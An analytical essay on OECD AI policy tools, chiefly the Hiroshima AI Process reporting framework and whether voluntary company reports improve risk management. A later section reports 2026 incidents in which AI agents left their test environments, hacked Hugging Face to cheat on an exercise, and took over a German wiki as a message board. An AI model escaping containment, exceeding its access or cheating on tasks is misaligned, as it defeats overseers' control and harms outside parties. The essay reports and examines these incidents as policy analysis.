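In June 2026 the OECD released the first version of its AI Policy Toolkit, which helps officials find policies to copy. Officials answer questions in up to six areas, such as data governance or education, and receive a list of the measures their country has and lacks. Each area takes about 15 to 30 minutes, according to the OECD's FAQ, *AI Policy Toolkit*. The answers stay private unless the officials choose to share them, so other governments can't use them to put pressure on a country that is behind.

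The Toolkit then suggests examples, preferably from the same region. Three language models classify each document as relevant or not to the policy in question, and OECD analysts check the doubtful cases. Neither step assesses whether the policy succeeded.

The design reflects what governments asked for. Participants at a workshop for Latin America and the Caribbean wanted a tool that would guide them without evaluating them. In interviews, officials from several regions told the OECD that carrying out a strategy was harder than writing it, and that they wanted to know how other countries had implemented their measures. The OECD is preparing factsheets on this, but the first version mostly directs officials to documents that governments have written about their own policies.

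### Would governments have acted anyway?

The OECD uses an invented digital ministry to illustrate how the Toolkit is meant to change policy. The ministry completes the questionnaire and finds that its country has an AI strategy and a national AI body, but no oversight mechanism and no AI training for public employees. It looks up examples from its region and can then contact the officials responsible for them. To demonstrate the Toolkit's influence, a real case would also need evidence that the ministry adopted something it would not have adopted otherwise. When the Toolkit was new, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica wrote on the OECD's blog that she expected concrete cases within a year, or by mid-2027.

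Thailand hosted two of the workshops at which officials helped to design the Toolkit, but it is also a candidate for OECD membership. Any change in its AI policy may therefore result more from its application than from anything it learned from its peers.

The timing of the first AI strategies also counts against the OECD's claim. Canada and China published theirs in 2017, and France, the United Kingdom and Germany followed in 2018, all before the OECD adopted its Recommendation. Governments were already watching and competing with each other, and may well have learned from their peers without needing an OECD database.

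The OECD is more confident. In *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), its staff write that countries use the AI Principles and related tools to shape policies and risk frameworks. The specific examples they then give are of jurisdictions that use the OECD's definition of an AI system and its description of the system's life cycle. These examples are good evidence that shared terms spread, but not much evidence on whether comparison changes policy.

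Better evidence would be difficult to collect. Researchers could count how often governments cite the OECD, but a ministry may cite it to justify a decision it has already made. Studies of policy diffusion often test whether countries become more likely to adopt a policy after their neighbours do, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave many governments the same reason to act at the same time. Comparing adherents with non-adherents could also mislead, because governments that choose to adhere are probably already more interested in AI policy. Drafts, minutes and interviews could show where an idea came from in a single country, but not how often governments take ideas from the OECD.

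The best-known case of an OECD comparison changing government policy comes from education. In December 2001, the first results of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, showed Germany below the average. The public was shocked, and within about two years the ministers of the German states had agreed on national education standards. PISA had much less effect in the United States, where results were roughly average. PISA tests students directly and publishes scores that anyone can rank, but the OECD's AI tools depend much more on what governments report about themselves. OECD officials have also tried to avoid public rankings of the kind that embarrassed Germany.

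## The turn to frontier AI and public reporting by companies

The fourth claim is that companies will manage AI risks better if they report publicly on how they do it. The OECD took up this idea after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew governments' attention to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Only a few companies build such models, and officials depend on those companies for much of what they know about the risks.

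### From Hiroshima to the OECD

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan. In October they issued the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", a looser term than "frontier AI". The first action, reprinted in the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, using internal and independent external testing. Other actions cover security, public reporting and ways of identifying AI-generated content.

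The Code had no monitoring mechanism. In their Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop one, and the G7 asked the OECD to design it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the final version, the Hiroshima reporting framework (often called HAIP), on 7 February 2025.

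Meanwhile, in May 2024, the OECD Council amended its own AI Recommendation to take account of generative and general-purpose AI. Under the revised safety principle, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The Council also called for measures against false information, where technically feasible, and asked organisations to manage risks with their suppliers and users. But it kept one set of principles for all AI systems and created no separate duties for frontier developers.

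An expert group on AI futures, which the OECD set up in 2023, contributed to *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, published in November 2024. The report's priority risks include companies racing to release AI without investing enough in safety, and inadequate methods for aligning a system's objectives with human values. Among other remedies, the report proposes that governments require or promote the disclosure of key information about some AI systems. The OECD cannot require companies to disclose anything, so its framework only promotes disclosure.

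### How a company files a report

The framework is meant to make companies examine their own practices as they answer the questions, let them compare themselves with others once the answers are published, and lead them over time to converge on common standards.

An organisation can file if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or an adherent to the AI Recommendation. This excludes Chinese developers. It also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments had joined the Hiroshima process's own "Friends Group", including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The entry requirements are otherwise loose, and those that have filed include Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school.

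The 2025 version had 39 questions on seven themes, which the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* sets out in full:

| Theme | Questions | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How do you test whether a system is ready to leave development? |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | Do you test in secure environments, and how? |
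| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities and limitations? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you report information about incidents publicly? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What research do you fund on security, fairness or robustness? |
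| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital literacy? |

The company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that the company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but does not assess the substance of the answers. Companies that file can appear under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

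The OECD can remove a company from that list on four grounds: it is not based in an eligible jurisdiction, it has not filed for over a year, it has ignored a request for further information, or it has given false information or acted inconsistently with its report. The last ground gives the reports some force, but a journalist, regulator or employee would probably have to discover the discrepancy first.

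The annual deadline has been flexible in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed on 15 April 2025, and their next reports are part of a round that opened in June 2026. The OECD had a good reason not to insist on the deadline, because it was rewriting the questionnaire in the meantime.

### What the first round showed

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. It said in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the analysis could only establish that developers had described such steps. Some of the descriptions are still informative. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, while few organisations had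 made much progress with watermarks and similar tools.

The summary also contains the best evidence that reporting prompts companies to examine their own practices. Several participants said that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These are real benefits, but they do not necessarily make a company's models safer.

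Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had filed reports, most of them Japanese and four American. The organisations had varied reasons for taking part, and they objected to the researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports. In the OECD's summary, participants argue that ranking could penalise honesty. This is a fair concern, since a company that admits a weakness might score worse than one that hides it. But without scoring, companies avoid the kind of public embarrassment that made PISA effective in Germany.

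The most thorough outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. Unlike earlier researchers, they also questioned organisations that had not filed reports. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is not representative. Even in this group, about half knew of the framework but not in any detail.

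Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mostly on its models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find a general policy in one report and a specific test in the other.

The reports also contained few numbers. Companies described their red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. These gaps were partly due to the questionnaire, because many questions asked whether a company did something without asking for details. Some of the largest developers, which had the most to report, relied heavily on links to their own documents. Anthropic's *G7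 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long and repeatedly refers readers to the company's website, where the text can change after the report is filed.

These problems weaken the case that the framework will improve companies' practice. If readers cannot tell good practice from bad, a company gains little by reporting strong safeguards and risks little by reporting weak ones. Bogen and colleagues ask the OECD to explain more clearly how reporting is supposed to lead to better practice. Their survey asked organisations that had filed reports whether doing so had encouraged changes to internal policy. This is the most direct test of the fourth claim, but the study gives no count of the answers.

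The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and that one co-author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared. It says the donations did not influence its findings. Its criticisms of large developers make a strong bias in their favour unlikely, but its assessment that the framework provides "significant value" deserves more caution.

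### The 2026 revision

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The new version distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI systems, so each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. It also includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as web browsers or other software.

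This addresses much of the criticism about comparability, but companies can tick a box as easily as they can write a vague paragraph, and the OECD still does not verify their answers.

More than 50 organisations pledged to file under the new version. By late November 2026 only about 20 of them appeared on the OECD's public list, and the OECD had moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Participation seems to depend on which governments promote it. No French organisation filed in 2025, but in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, nine of the 31 reports in the year's first round were French.

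The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* introduces those 31 reports, which organisations submitted between June and September. A second OECD post, *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

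These figures are based on what volunteers said about themselves, so they don't show how common the practices are in the industry or whether the practices work. The gap between 20 and eight is still useful, because a company has little reason to understate its own precautions.

### Would the reports have warned anyone?

In 2026, agents from several frontier developers left their test environments. This is a hard test for the framework, which includes questions about both secure testing and incidents.

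In July, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity exercise. This account comes from the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incidents monitor. On 6 August, Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) reported that Anthropic and then Meta had admitted similar incidents. Another monitor entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), also names the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest post of 4 December, adds Google.

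The OECD's list of reports shows which frontier and other large developers had filed by late November 2026:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | filed | filed |
| Google | filed | filed |
| OpenAI | filed | filed |
| Microsoft | filed | filed |
| Amazon | filed | pledged, not filed |
| Cohere | not filed | filed |
| Mistral AI | not filed | pledged, not filed |
| Meta | not filed | not filed |
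| xAI | not filed | not filed |
| Moonshot | not eligible | not eligible |

Of the five developers whose agents escaped, three had filed in both years. A reader of their 2025 reports would have learned little about the danger. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company answered that, partly to prevent leaks, it tested in environments "which meet high security standards", with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. This answer could easily have reassured a reader, but it does not explain how OpenAI would stop a model from reaching the internet.

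No one could fairly expect a report from April 2025 to predict an incident in July 2026. The 2026 reports are a fairer test, but they came out too late to warn anyone. The OECD's list dates all 31 to 2 October, weeks after the companies had begun to disclose the incidents themselves. Anthropic's and Google's reports covered the second quarter, which ended before the first disclosures in July.

An earlier incident shows the problem more clearly. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The public learned of this only in September, when Reuters uncovered it and the company then confirmed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI conceded in a statement quoted by CTech that its disclosure practices "need to expand", and it promised a new framework for reporting cyberattacks by escaped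 agents. By then it had been taking part in the OECD's reporting framework for well over a year.

The design of the questionnaire explains much of this. The 2025 version asked how a company handles and shares information about incidents, but did not ask for a list of its incidents. A company could therefore describe its procedures truthfully without mentioning any failures. The OECD may request extra submissions between rounds, which would be an obvious step after an escape, but an annual questionnaire is badly suited to the number of incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

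It is harder to judge from these cases whether reporting makes companies more careful, because nobody knows what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done without it. The causes are discouraging, though. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies blamed minor operational mistakes that had left agents with online access, and tasks so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating. A serious internal review of secure testing, which the reporting form asks about, might have caught the operational mistakes. Both companies had answered that question a year earlier, which suggests that filling in the form did not prompt such a review, or that the review missed the problem.

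### Voluntary and public, or binding and confidential

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the OECD can penalise them only by removing their name and logo from a web page.

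The Act's advantage is that an authority can demand documents and check them. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), another AI-written monitor entry, the EU is investigating that incident. But companies send most of this information to regulators in confidence, and the public learned of the wiki takeover through journalists. It is also less certain how far the Act covers models that a company is still testing internally. By contrast, anyone can read the Hiroshima framework's reports, but nobody has checked them.

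Defenders of the framework say that it complements regulation. A company can describe its practices once for readers in Japan, Canada and Europe. Salesforce, which has filed in both years, makes this argument on the OECD's blog. Companies that have organised their evidence for a voluntary report should also find it easier to comply when a binding law takes effect. In Floridi's terms, this would make the framework iterative soft law.

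There is some evidence that the two sets of requirements overlap. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a comparison by the French safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the AI Act or its Code of Practice also covers. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the European requirements, which amounts to a little under half of all the questions.

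Ségerie and Salter mostly describe companies reusing their EU paperwork for the OECD's questionnaire, which saves effort but does not prepare them for regulation. The argument that the questionnaire helps companies prepare is more convincing for a small company in a country without a law like the EU's. The questionnaire may be the first structured list of AI risks its managers have worked through, and Bogen and colleagues think answering it could help organisations with less mature processes improve their internal risk management. Their study also found that these companies have the fewest staff to spare for it.
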